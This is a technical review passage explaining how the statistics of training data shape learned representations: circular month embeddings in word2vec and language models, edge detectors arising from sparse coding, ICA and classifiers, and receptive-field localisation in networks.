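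They begin with *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these vectors from a single pairwise statistic, namely how often two words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j together in a short stretch of text. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* M* has entries

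M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry of M* is zero if the two words occur together only as often as chance would predict. If they occur together three times as often as that, the entry is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and no entry can exceed 2. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns the main eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. We can therefore calculate the embeddings from the matrix without training the model.

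The next step is to assume *translation symmetry*: how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and February should then have the same entry in M* as November and December. Since the year wraps around, the months' part of M* has the same form as the covariance matrix of pixels in a ring, and its eigenvectors are again waves. The slowest waves complete one cycle a year. If m is the number of the month, they give it the coordinates

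(cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12),

which place the twelve months evenly around a circle. Faster waves add further circles in other dimensions, on which the months go around two or more times a year.

How large each circle is depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with time. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve describes the months well. If the year has length 2 and σ is the distance over which the curve falls by a factor of e ≈ 2.72, the wave with n cycles a year has amplitude

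aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

With σ = 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the amplitudes are

a₁ = 1/√(1 + 2.47) ≈ 0.54, a₂ = 1/√(1 + 9.87) ≈ 0.30 and a₃ = 1/√(1 + 22.2) ≈ 0.21.

The first circle then accounts for a little over half of the variance among the months, so it dominates a two-dimensional plot. In three dimensions, the next wave bends the circle into a saddle. If σ were much smaller, the amplitudes would be nearly equal and no single circle would stand out. The formula strictly applies to a very large number of evenly spaced words. On real text, it predicts the ratios between amplitudes better than their absolute sizes.

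Karkada and colleagues tested the theory with embeddings learned from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and with the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, the months formed a circle close to the predicted shape. The researchers left May out when finding the main dimensions of the word embeddings, because "may" is also a common verb. The ambiguity was not a problem in Gemma when the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

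Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the theory predicts an open curve instead of a circle, and both systems had an open curve. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence no longer depends only on the time between them. Locations work similarly in two dimensions. For the 48 adjoining US states, the main components vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts if co-occurrence depends on distance. But the largest component in Gemma separated state names that the model splits into two pieces, such as New York, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues excluded this component, which had nothing to do with geography, before making the comparison.

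### Removing the month pairs

The months form a circle in the right order even when the information about how often they occur together is removed. Karkada and colleagues describe this test as removing all sentences that contain two months, but they actually edited the matrix, setting every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then calculated new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The similarities between the new month vectors closely matched the entries that had been removed.

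Other words still carry the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. In a simplified model in which every word has a season, Karkada and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues for the yearly wave grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months therefore hardly affects the pattern. They also calculated embeddings for the months and just ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and recovered the correct order of the months. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen".

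The circle's robustness also depends partly on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than there are words. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words reproduce M* exactly, including the zeros. With fewer dimensions, the model can represent only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, including the seasons. As with images, the experiment shows which change in the data is relevant. Removing the circle would require removing the seasons from the text as a whole.

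### Other symmetries

Months have a simple symmetry, a shift around a ring. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to many other symmetries. A symmetry *group* is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all the rotations of a sphere. Storan and colleagues prove that if M* stays the same when any transformation in the group rearranges the words, the embeddings consist of the group's *irreducible representations*. These are basic patterns that combine to form any other pattern on the group, as pure tones combine to form any sound. For shifts around a ring they are the waves above, and for rotations of a sphere they lead to spherical harmonics, which are waves on the sphere's surface.

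Storan and colleagues tested three families of "words" (months, musical chords, and stars and constellations). They calculated where each item should lie, rotated the predictions to fit the actual vectors as well as possible, and measured the average cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match. Shuffling the labels shows how high a score the fitting alone can produce.

| Items | Source | Match | Shuffled labels |
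|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 24 major and minor chords | 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 188 stars and constellations | Activity of Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 39 stars and constellations | Four guides to the night sky | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The symmetries are all approximate. Replacing each entry for two months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart explained 87% of the variation in the months' part of M*. For chords, the symmetry group consists of transpositions, which move every note by the same interval, and inversions, which turn major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Averaging over transpositions alone explained 83% of the variation with 26 free numbers. Averaging over the whole group still explained 82%, with only 19. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82%.

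The chords also show that symmetry determines which patterns are possible, while the rest of the statistics determine which of them dominate. The group allows five kinds of circle, including one that goes up in semitones (C, C sharp, D) and one that goes up in fifths (C, G, D). Which circle is largest depends on which chords occur near each other. In Bach it is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. Music with the same symmetry, but with chords a semitone apart occurring near each other, would produce a different largest circle. The 0.98 in the table is the match for the circle of fifths, and the match falls to 0.94 and 0.80 for the next two circles.

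Other researchers had found that language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. According to the theory, this sphere should be only the first in a series of spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found the harmonics in the predicted order in five of the seven models they examined. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the second set of harmonics had a match score of 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled labels.

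### What the proofs leave to the learner

Both sets of theorems concern word embeddings. For these, the geometry follows from M* by algebra, so a close match mainly confirms that the text is nearly symmetric. For large language models, the result is empirical, as both papers acknowledge. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that such models learn pairwise correlations between words before more complicated regularities. This would explain why the early patterns resemble word embeddings, though no theorem yet guarantees it.

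The evidence from the sky has another weakness, because Storan and colleagues used Mistral's activity, not its training text, to estimate how similarity falls with distance. The close match shows that the activity is roughly symmetric under rotations of the sky, but not where the symmetry came from. Their evidence about text comes from the four star guides, which they selected from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them already correlated with position in the sky. The Wikipedia sample, though 130 times larger, showed no such correlation. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides was enough to match Mistral's score. Mistral's training text may well have included that much, but it may also have included tables of star coordinates.

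The statistics do not fully determine even word embeddings. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. It fits the product WW′ᵀ to M*, where W and W′ are the two sets of vectors. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W with WA and W′ with W′(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. Vectors arranged in a circle therefore fit the text as well as vectors arranged in a long, thin ellipse. Karkada and colleagues obtain a circle by assuming that the two sets of vectors start as rotated copies of each other, because gradient descent then keeps them balanced throughout training. The starting weights thus remove this freedom, which is larger than the freedom in whitening, where only rotations are allowed.

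The circle of months does fairly well when the learner varies, which is one of the two tests for a feature fixed by the data. It appears in word embeddings and in a much larger network with a different architecture and objective. The other test, varying the data, is incomplete. Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics behind word embeddings, but neither they nor Storan and colleagues retrained a language model on altered text. The theory also covers only words with a suitable symmetry, which Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to lack.

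Neither group compared its circles with people's judgements of which months are alike. Karkada and colleagues mention language models that arrange the names of hues around a colour wheel despite learning only from text. If people's judgements of colour formed the same circle, the cause could still be different, because people see colours as well as read about them. Similarly, people live through the seasons, and the seasons also affect what they write, so people and language models could share a circle of months because of the seasons, without either having learned it from the other's data.

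## Sparse coding and the appearance of edge detectors

Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined, and edge detectors are only one of the many sets of filters that different rotations produce. Only the higher-order statistics of natural images could single out edge detectors. An example with two signals shows how this can work.

### Two sources and a rotation

Suppose that two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each have mean 0, variance 1 and a Laplace distribution:

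p(s) = (1/√2) e^(−√2|s|).

Such a source is usually close to zero and occasionally large. A system receives the sources after a rotation by an unknown angle θ, so its first signal is

u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ.

At every angle θ, u has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 and is uncorrelated with the second signal. The covariance matrix is therefore always the identity matrix, so θ cannot be determined from it.

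Fourth powers do depend on θ. The *excess kurtosis* of a signal with mean 0 is

K(u) = E[u⁴] / E[u²]² − 3,

where E stands for the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian signal and positive for one with a sharper peak and heavier tails. A Laplace signal has K = 3, and for the mixture

K(u) = 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis of u is 3 when u is one of the sources and falls to 1.5 at 45°. A learner that rotates its outputs to maximise their kurtosis therefore recovers the sources, apart from their order and signs. Penalising the average absolute value of the outputs also works, because E|u| is about 0.71 along a source axis and 0.75 at 45°.

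The angle a learner finds still depends on its objective and on the sources. A learner that *minimised* kurtosis would settle at 45°, and one that used only variances and correlations would not favour any angle. If the sources were Gaussian, K would be 0 at every angle and no learner could find the axes, whatever its objective, which is why theorems on unique recovery exclude that case.

### Olshausen and Field's algorithm

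Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied this idea to photographs in 1996. They conjectured that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one natural image. Their model builds an image patch I by adding up *basis functions* φᵢ, which are fixed patterns of light and dark:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

The activity aᵢ of each unit changes from patch to patch. Learning reduces the cost

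E = ½ Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is the sparseness penalty, where λ sets its weight and σ its scale. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties: |z|, log(1 + z²) and −e^(−z²). For the same total squared activity, all three are smaller when the activity is concentrated in fewer units. With |z|, for example, one unit with activity 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two units with activity of about 0.71 each give a penalty of about 1.41.

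Learning alternates between two steps. The first finds the best activities for a given patch while the basis functions stay fixed. Each activity follows

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until it stops changing. Here bᵢ measures how well φᵢ matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much φᵢ overlaps with φⱼ. A unit becomes active if its pattern fits the patch, but the middle term holds it back if other active units already account for the same part, and the last term pulls every activity towards zero.

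The second step changes the basis functions, using an average over many patches:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + η E[aᵢ (I − Î)],

where Î is the reconstruction. The pattern of each active unit thus moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed. One loophole remains, because the system could avoid the penalty by shrinking all the activities and enlarging all the basis functions. Olshausen and Field closed it by adjusting the length of each basis function so that every activity kept the same variance.

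Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, which they first filtered to flatten the power spectrum and remove the finest detail. The 192 basis functions began as random patterns. After about 400,000 presentations of 16 × 16 pixel patches, nearly all of them were localised, oriented and *bandpass*, meaning that each covered a limited range of spatial frequencies. The main exceptions were a few coarse patterns that were not localised. The full set covered all positions, angles and scales. When Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's receptive field with single spots, it looked much like the unit's basis function.

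These fields resemble those of *simple cells*, the neurons in the primary visual cortex that behave roughly like linear filters. The learned functions, however, covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the fields of simple cells cover about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. Learning still made the code much sparser, with the activities reaching a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 for random basis functions under the same penalty.

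Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images of scattered, independent pixels, and gratings from mixtures of a few striped gratings. It learned Gabor-like functions only from natural images and images composed of Gabor patches. Only the images changed between runs, so the features pass the second test for a feature fixed by the data. Olshausen and Field remark that the result for natural images should not be surprising, because such images contain localised, oriented structures.

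### Independent components

Edge filters also emerge from an objective with no explicit sparseness penalty. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for filters W whose outputs u = Wx are statistically independent, meaning that their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Independence is stronger than being uncorrelated. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, passed each output through an S-shaped curve and maximised the joint entropy of the results. Maximising this entropy makes the outputs independent when the curve matches the cumulative distribution of the sources, as the fly's response curve matched the cumulative distribution of contrasts.

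Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. They whitened the patches first, which left the algorithm little to find except a rotation, with 10,296 free angles. Most of the resulting filters were localised and oriented, and several random starting points gave similar results. The average excess kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04. Two other ways of whitening the same patches gave much lower averages: 3.74 for principal components, which are approximately waves, and 4.5 for filters shaped like small spots with a surround. As in the two-source example, some directions in the whitened data give especially sparse outputs, and in photographs these directions correspond to edges.

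Most of these filters were very fine, whereas Olshausen and Field had found a wide range of scales. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed photographs, it produced basis functions at many scales, so part of the difference came from the preprocessing.

The two objectives are also closer than they look. Bell and Sejnowski's S-shaped curve works best for sources with heavy tails, so it builds in a preference for sparse outputs. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that both methods, along with several models of learning in neurons, are versions of one rule. In *Hebbian* learning, a connection grows when its input and the neuron's output are active together. A nonlinear version changes the weights w by

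Δw = η x f(w · x).

If f is linear, with f(u) = u, the average change is ηCw, and the only input statistic it depends on is the covariance matrix C. If f is nonlinear, the change also depends on higher-order statistics. A broad class of nonlinear functions produces orientation-selective receptive fields on natural images, although their exact shapes depend on f.

Restricted Boltzmann machines have a different objective but give a similar result. These networks use hidden units to learn to assign high probability to their training data. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* reports that one trained on whitened photographs learned filters fairly similar to those of ICA.

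### Efficient codes for sound

These methods are not specific to images. Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, applied ICA to short stretches of sound. Animal calls produced long filters, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies, while environmental sounds produced shorter filters, each tuned to a wider band at higher frequencies. Only a combination of the two kinds of sound reproduced how bandwidth increases with frequency in auditory nerve fibres. The match with the ear therefore depends on which sounds are in the training set.

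Lewicki's model did not explain how the nerve could transmit sound in spikes, or why its fibres tend to fire at a particular point in each cycle of a tone. Smith and Lewicki, in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, addressed both problems with a code that places short learned waveforms at exact moments:

x(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(t − τᵢ),

where τᵢ is the time of event i, aᵢ its strength and φᵢ the waveform it uses. The learned waveforms resembled the filters of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sounds by frequency. According to *Neurobiology* (2006), a commentary in *Nature* on their later work, the sparsest code for natural sounds consists of brief events whose precise timing carries much of the information.

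Filters learned from speech also match the auditory nerve. Lewicki showed this for American English, and Stilp and Assgari (2015) extended the work to 14 languages. But people speak to be heard, so speech may have adapted to the ear, as Lewicki suggested, rather than the ear to speech. Photographs of forests don't have this problem, because trees did not evolve to suit the visual cortex.

### The variety of receptive fields

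Olshausen and Field's three penalties gave similar results when judged only by whether the basis functions looked like edges. Comparing the whole population of learned fields with those in the cortex is a stricter test. Many simple cells have *globular* receptive fields, which are roughly round and have no preferred angle. Experiments that used bars and gratings to find cells could easily miss these, but newer methods have found considerable proportions of them in macaques, ferrets and mice. Early sparse coding and ICA models produced few or no globular fields, and their oriented fields tended to have more stripes than those of macaques.

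Researchers have reduced this mismatch in several ways. The usual penalties limit the units' average activity. *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input* (Rehn and Sommer, 2006) limited the number of active units instead, and its model accurately predicted the distribution of shapes in cats and monkeys. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) obtained the full diversity of shapes from a network of spiking neurons in which each connection changes using only information available at that connection.

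*Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) compares two models that differ only in how they combine patterns. The first is linear and adds the patterns together, although in a real scene a branch that crosses in front of another hides part of the one behind. The second takes, at each pixel, the value with the larger magnitude. If one pattern has the value 0.8 at a pixel and the other −0.3, the linear model gives 0.5 and the second model gives 0.8. Each model learned its own level of sparseness.

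Both models learned many Gabor-like fields. The occlusion model learned a much higher share of globular fields in every comparison, and its share was close to those measured in animals. But Bornschein and colleagues acknowledge that linear models can also produce many globular fields, given a particular penalty or a particular combination of sparseness and number of units. Preprocessing also affected the share of globular fields and the shapes of the oriented fields.

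These different changes all bring the models closer to the cortex, so we cannot tell from the match which of them the cortex uses. The biological measurements are also unsettled. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* reports that recordings from cats reproduced only part of the distribution found in macaques, and suggests that this may be due to the difference in species or in the images used to test the cells.

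The number of units can matter even more. A sparse coder with as many units as training images could store one whole image in each unit. It could then reconstruct each image perfectly with only one active unit, and it would have no edge detectors. Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) came close to this in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, when they trained sparse coders on 5,000 small photographs. With 2,000 basis functions, many were copies of entire training images. So a sparseness penalty leads to edge detectors only if the learner has too few units to memorise its data.

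### How much do edge filters improve the code?

Efficient coding would be a better explanation of edge detectors in the brain if they made the code much more efficient. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured the improvement. (V1 is the primary visual cortex.) Their main measure was the *multi-information*, the total statistical dependence among a code's outputs:

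I(y) = Σⱼ h(yⱼ) − h(y),

where h is the entropy. It is zero if the outputs are independent, and this is the quantity that ICA aims to minimise.

Eichhorn and colleagues used about 40,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels from photographs taken around Bristol, in colour and in grey. Their baseline was random whitening, which removes all pairwise correlations and then applies a random rotation. Its filters have no recognisable shape. The table gives the reduction in multi-information compared with raw pixels, in bits per output.

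| Filters | Grey | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| Symmetric whitening (centre-surround) | 3.15 | 4.13 |
| Principal components | 3.16 | 4.13 |
| ICA (edge filters) | 3.20 | 4.20 |

Edge filters removed the most redundancy, but they accounted for only 2.4% of the total reduction in grey images and 3.2% in colour. Removing pairwise correlations accounted for the rest, whichever rotation followed. An earlier study of the same photographs had reported an advantage of over 100% for ICA in colour. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce this result, and calculated from the kurtosis reported in that study that the advantage could only have been less than 15%.

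If a system rounds its outputs, edge filters need up to one more bit per output than principal components to reach the same reconstruction error. Because edge filters overlap, small rounding errors in their outputs become larger errors in the pixels.

The same photographs also violate the assumption that images are sums of independent sources. A mixture of many independent sources is close to Gaussian. For example, an equal mixture of 144 independent sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 10, would have an excess kurtosis of 10/144 ≈ 0.07. But the outputs of random whitening, which are mixtures of the ICA outputs, had approximately a Laplace distribution, whose excess kurtosis is 3. To confirm that the ICA outputs were dependent, Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each one separately across patches, which destroys any dependence between them. Mixtures of the shuffled outputs were almost exactly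 Gaussian.

A much simpler model fitted the patches better than ICA did. It assumes that whitened patches have the same distribution in every direction and describes only their overall contrast. It has two adjustable parameters, while ICA has 10,440 for the colour patches. Every rotation of the filters fits equally well under this model, so their shapes make no difference. Bell and Sejnowski found higher kurtosis for edge filters than for other whitening filters, so real patches are not perfectly symmetrical in this way. But much of what makes natural images non-Gaussian appears to be variation in contrast, which affects many filter outputs at once.

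### Replies to Eichhorn and colleagues

One possible reply is that linear ICA is too simple a model of the cortex. In Olshausen and Field's algorithm, units compete to represent each patch, and there can be more units than the patch has dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) argues that this competition could explain why simple cells respond slightly nonlinearly. Eichhorn and colleagues agree that a model with extra units and noise might fit images about as well as their two-number model, but they cite an early comparison in which the extra units did not improve efficiency.

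Nonlinear codes may also remove more redundancy. Many neurons divide their response by the activity of their neighbours, which compensates for variation in contrast. Eichhorn and colleagues cite preliminary results suggesting that combining this division with oriented filters improves the code by about 10%. Division alone was only 2% worse than the combination, so orientation still contributed little.

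It is harder to judge how much redundancy any code could remove. Two estimates that assume no particular image model disagree about how much higher-order redundancy natural images contain. In one it is very small, and in the other it is larger than pairwise redundancy. Eichhorn and colleagues see technical problems with both.

Edge detectors may serve a purpose other than removing redundancy. Eichhorn and colleagues suggest that they help to infer the three-dimensional shape of objects, and Olshausen and Field had argued earlier that a sparse code is easier for later stages to use. Neither benefit would necessarily appear in a count of bits.

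The size of the gain matters less for the question of which features the data determine. In the two-source example, the average absolute output is only 6% higher at the worst angle than at the best, but minimising it still finds the axes exactly. Likewise, a 3% advantage is enough for ICA to find edge filters reliably. Eichhorn and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that brains have edge detectors *because* these reduce redundancy, but not the finding that learners trained to reduce redundancy acquire edge detectors from natural images.

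### The contributions of the images and the objective

Bergstra and colleagues noticed that sparse coders learn almost the same edge detector many times over, at different positions, angles and sizes. They therefore built a model that learns a single pattern and shifts, rotates and stretches it to make all the others. These transformations were built in, so the model had to learn only the pattern from the images. The pattern became a Gabor-like edge detector, and 100 photographs were more than enough to learn it. For a given reconstruction error, this model needed about half as many active units as ordinary sparse coding.

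Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, instead assumed a Gabor shape and used photographs to adjust its details. Size, spatial frequency and the ratio of length to width changed most during learning, and they became strongly linked, so that larger filters had coarser stripes. Learning the angle and phase (the position of the stripes within the filter) brought no benefit. Loxley also varied how fast the learning rule could adapt each property, which produced some codes that distinguished angles sharply and others that did so for spatial frequencies.

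The data thus determine that a learner will develop localised, oriented filters if it rewards sparse or independent outputs and has too few units to memorise its inputs. This fairly wide class of learners develops such filters even when the penalty, the learning rule or the way patterns combine changes, but not when the images are built from single pixels or gratings. Researchers mostly compared the filters by general appearance or by the distribution of their shapes rather than one by one, so they have shown agreement only in the kind of filter. The share of globular fields, the number of stripes and the sharpness of tuning all vary with the learner.

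The sparseness objective favors some rotations over others, which pairwise statistics cannot do. But it need not be an explicit penalty, since image classifiers learn edge detectors without one.

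## Edge detectors without a sparseness objective

An image classifier's objective depends only on whether its answers are right, with no term for sparse or independent activity. Yet Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) point out in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that AlexNet's first-layer filters look much like the filters that ICA learns from patches of the same photographs. They also measured the excess kurtosis of the first-layer filters' outputs in three convolutional networks during training. It stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, when the Gabor filters appeared.

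Pairwise statistics explain some of what these filters have in common. For a simple linear convolutional network, Chowers and Weiss proved that after t steps of gradient descent from small random weights, the energy profile is approximately

eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ] / sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the root-mean-square size of the patches along component i. After a few steps the bracket is close to tηsᵢ², so eᵢ is proportional to sᵢ and coarse patterns dominate. After very many steps the bracket reaches 1 and eᵢ is proportional to 1/sᵢ, which is whitening. In between, the layer has whitened the coarse patterns but has hardly begun to learn the finest ones, so it responds most to middle frequencies. Real classifiers behave similarly. Ten pixels apart, raw colour values had a correlation above 0.5, but the outputs of a trained first layer had a correlation of only about 0.2.

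Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined, so this formula cannot explain why the filters are small striped patches. Kurtosis rises as the filters appear, which suggests that higher-order statistics select the rotation but does not prove it. The architecture also helps keep the filters local, because a convolutional filter of 7 × 7 pixels covers only a small part of a large photograph.

Calling a first-layer unit an "edge detector" also overstates what it can do. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) proves that no single linear unit can separate edges of arbitrary colours from random noise. Such a unit adds up red, green and blue with fixed weights, so it responds to an edge only in certain colours. In the network VGG-16, the best first-layer units distinguished edges from noise with about 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best units exceeded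 90% for most angles only from the third layer on.

### Localisation in a fully connected network

In a *fully connected* network, every unit in the first hidden layer has a weight for every pixel. Such a network could imitate a convolutional network if most of these weights were zero, but ordinary training on photographs does not produce this pattern. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found artificial images on which training does produce it.

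To make an image, they first drew a Gaussian random pattern z in which the correlation between two pixels a distance d apart is e^(−(d/ξ)²). They then transformed each pixel separately:

x = ψ(gz) / Z(g),

where ψ is an S-shaped curve and Z(g) keeps the variance at 1. When g is small, ψ is nearly a straight line, and the image remains blurry and almost Gaussian. When g is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, so the image consists of light and dark areas with sharp edges between them.

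The network had 100 hidden units and learned to classify 28 × 28 pixel images by their correlation length, which was either ξ = 2.8 or ξ = 5.6 pixels. It saw new images at every training step and reached over 98% accuracy. About half the units became localised, and these detected the longer correlations. The other half became mixtures of a few waves that covered the whole image.

Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance as the first set. The network did almost as well, but none of its units became localised. The network, the task and the pairwise statistics were the same in both runs, so the higher-order statistics must have caused the localisation.

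To measure localisation, they used the *inverse participation ratio* of a unit's weights:

IPR(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)².

If only one pixel has a nonzero weight w, the ratio is w⁴/(w²)² = 1. If all 784 pixels have the same weight c, the ratio is 784c⁴/(784c²)² = 1/784 ≈ 0.0013. A single wave across the whole image scores about 1.5/784 ≈ 0.0019, and equal weights on a 4 × 4 patch score 1/16 ≈ 0.063. The ratio does not depend on where the large weights are, so sixteen scattered pixels would also score 0.063. Ingrosso and Goldt therefore also inspected the fields, and found that they were compact, with centres spread across the image.

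A simplified model with one neuron shows how localisation arises. The neuron's average weight change is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the covariance of the images and one that depends on their *fourth-order cumulant*, the part of the correlation among four pixels that pairwise correlations do not account for. The cumulant is zero for Gaussian images. The neuron became localised with both parts, and more so as g increased, but it did not become localised at any g with the covariance part alone.

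Localisation also appeared with a different activation function and a different measure of error, and a convolutional network given the same task learned similar filters. However, most experiments kept the second layer's weights fixed. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained both layers, some units became localised early in training but later acquired waves as well.

### Which non-Gaussian images produce localisation

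Images can be strongly non-Gaussian without producing localised fields. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) worked out what else images need to produce localised fields in a single neuron that learns Ingrosso and Goldt's task. They place the pixels on a ring and require that pixels far apart are almost independent, that shifting an image around the ring does not change its probability, and that an image is as probable as its negative. Photographs roughly meet these conditions once their average brightness is subtracted.

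The neuron's output is w · x when this is positive and 0 otherwise. It should be 1 for images with long correlations and 0 for images with short ones. For a large number of pixels, and with some simplifying assumptions about how pixels depend on one another, the weights at first follow

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w / √(w · Σ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where τ is the learning rate, Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two kinds of image, and the function φ acts on each entry separately. Multiplying by Σ₁ blends each weight with its neighbours, so an entry a inside the brackets is large where the neuron already has a cluster of large weights. The function φ determines how fast that cluster grows, while the last term limits the overall size of the weights.

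The matrices contain only pairwise statistics, so higher-order statistics can enter only through φ. This function depends on the *marginal distribution* of a pixel, which is how often each brightness occurs at that pixel regardless of the others. For pixels with variance 1 and excess kurtosis K, and for small a,

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) (a − Ka³/6).

If every pixel is either −1 or 1, K is −2, its lowest possible value, and the bracket becomes a + a³/3. This exceeds a by 1.3% at a = 0.2 and by 8.3% at a = 0.5, so the strongest cluster grows disproportionately fast until the neuron has a single localised field. If K is positive, φ slows the strongest cluster's growth, and the weights settle into a wave.

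Simulations agreed with this prediction. Lufkin and colleagues varied K in two families of artificial data, with 30 random starts for each setting. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when K was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. The equation strictly holds only until the weights begin to localise, but for two-valued pixels it predicted the exact position of the final peak in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten hidden units followed the same rule, although some of their units did not localise when the second layer was also trained.

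ICA optimises for outputs that are far from Gaussian in either direction. It learned localised fields from data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, whereas the theory predicts that the neuron would learn waves from such data. The data alone therefore do not determine whether localised fields appear across a class of models that includes both ICA and this neuron, because the result also depends on the objective.

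Lufkin and colleagues also identified a large family of non-Gaussian data that should never produce localisation in their neuron. In an *elliptical distribution*, points of equal probability density form ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. Elliptical distributions include Gaussians and others with far heavier tails. For all of them, the average of the images that activate the neuron is proportional to Σ₁w, as for Gaussian images. The heavy tails change the size of this average but not its direction, so they give no cluster of weights an advantage. Under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices, Lufkin and colleagues proved that the weights can settle only into waves. They tested three elliptical distributions, including one for which the kurtosis of the neuron's input is infinite. The final weights differed from a perfect wave (or, in one case, from a constant) by 4% to 10%.

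This result matters for photographs because their distribution is roughly elliptical. The two-parameter model that fitted Eichhorn and colleagues' patches better than ICA describes an elliptical distribution. Much of what makes photographs non-Gaussian would therefore not help this neuron localise. It would have to rely on the ways photographs depart from the elliptical model, such as their edges.

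### Fully connected networks and photographs

Researchers have obtained local fields in fully connected networks trained on real photographs by removing weights. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) used ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. They trained a network with three hidden layers, deleted the smallest 30% of the weights in each layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. They repeated this cycle many times. By the time they had removed 99% of the weights, accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%, which is poor for ImageNet but well above the 0.1% expected by chance.

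The first-layer units then had an average of 31 connections each, but some had many more. Removing these units did the most damage. These units' remaining connections were close together in the image. Many formed vertical or horizontal strips, and some had positive weights alongside negative ones, as Gabor filters do. Similar filters appeared in different parts of the image, although the architecture didn't force them to be alike.

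In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as the photographs. The remaining connections were scattered, with no obvious structure. Deleting weights at random from a network trained on photographs did not produce local fields either. Local fields therefore require both the higher-order statistics of the photographs and a suitable way of choosing which weights to delete.

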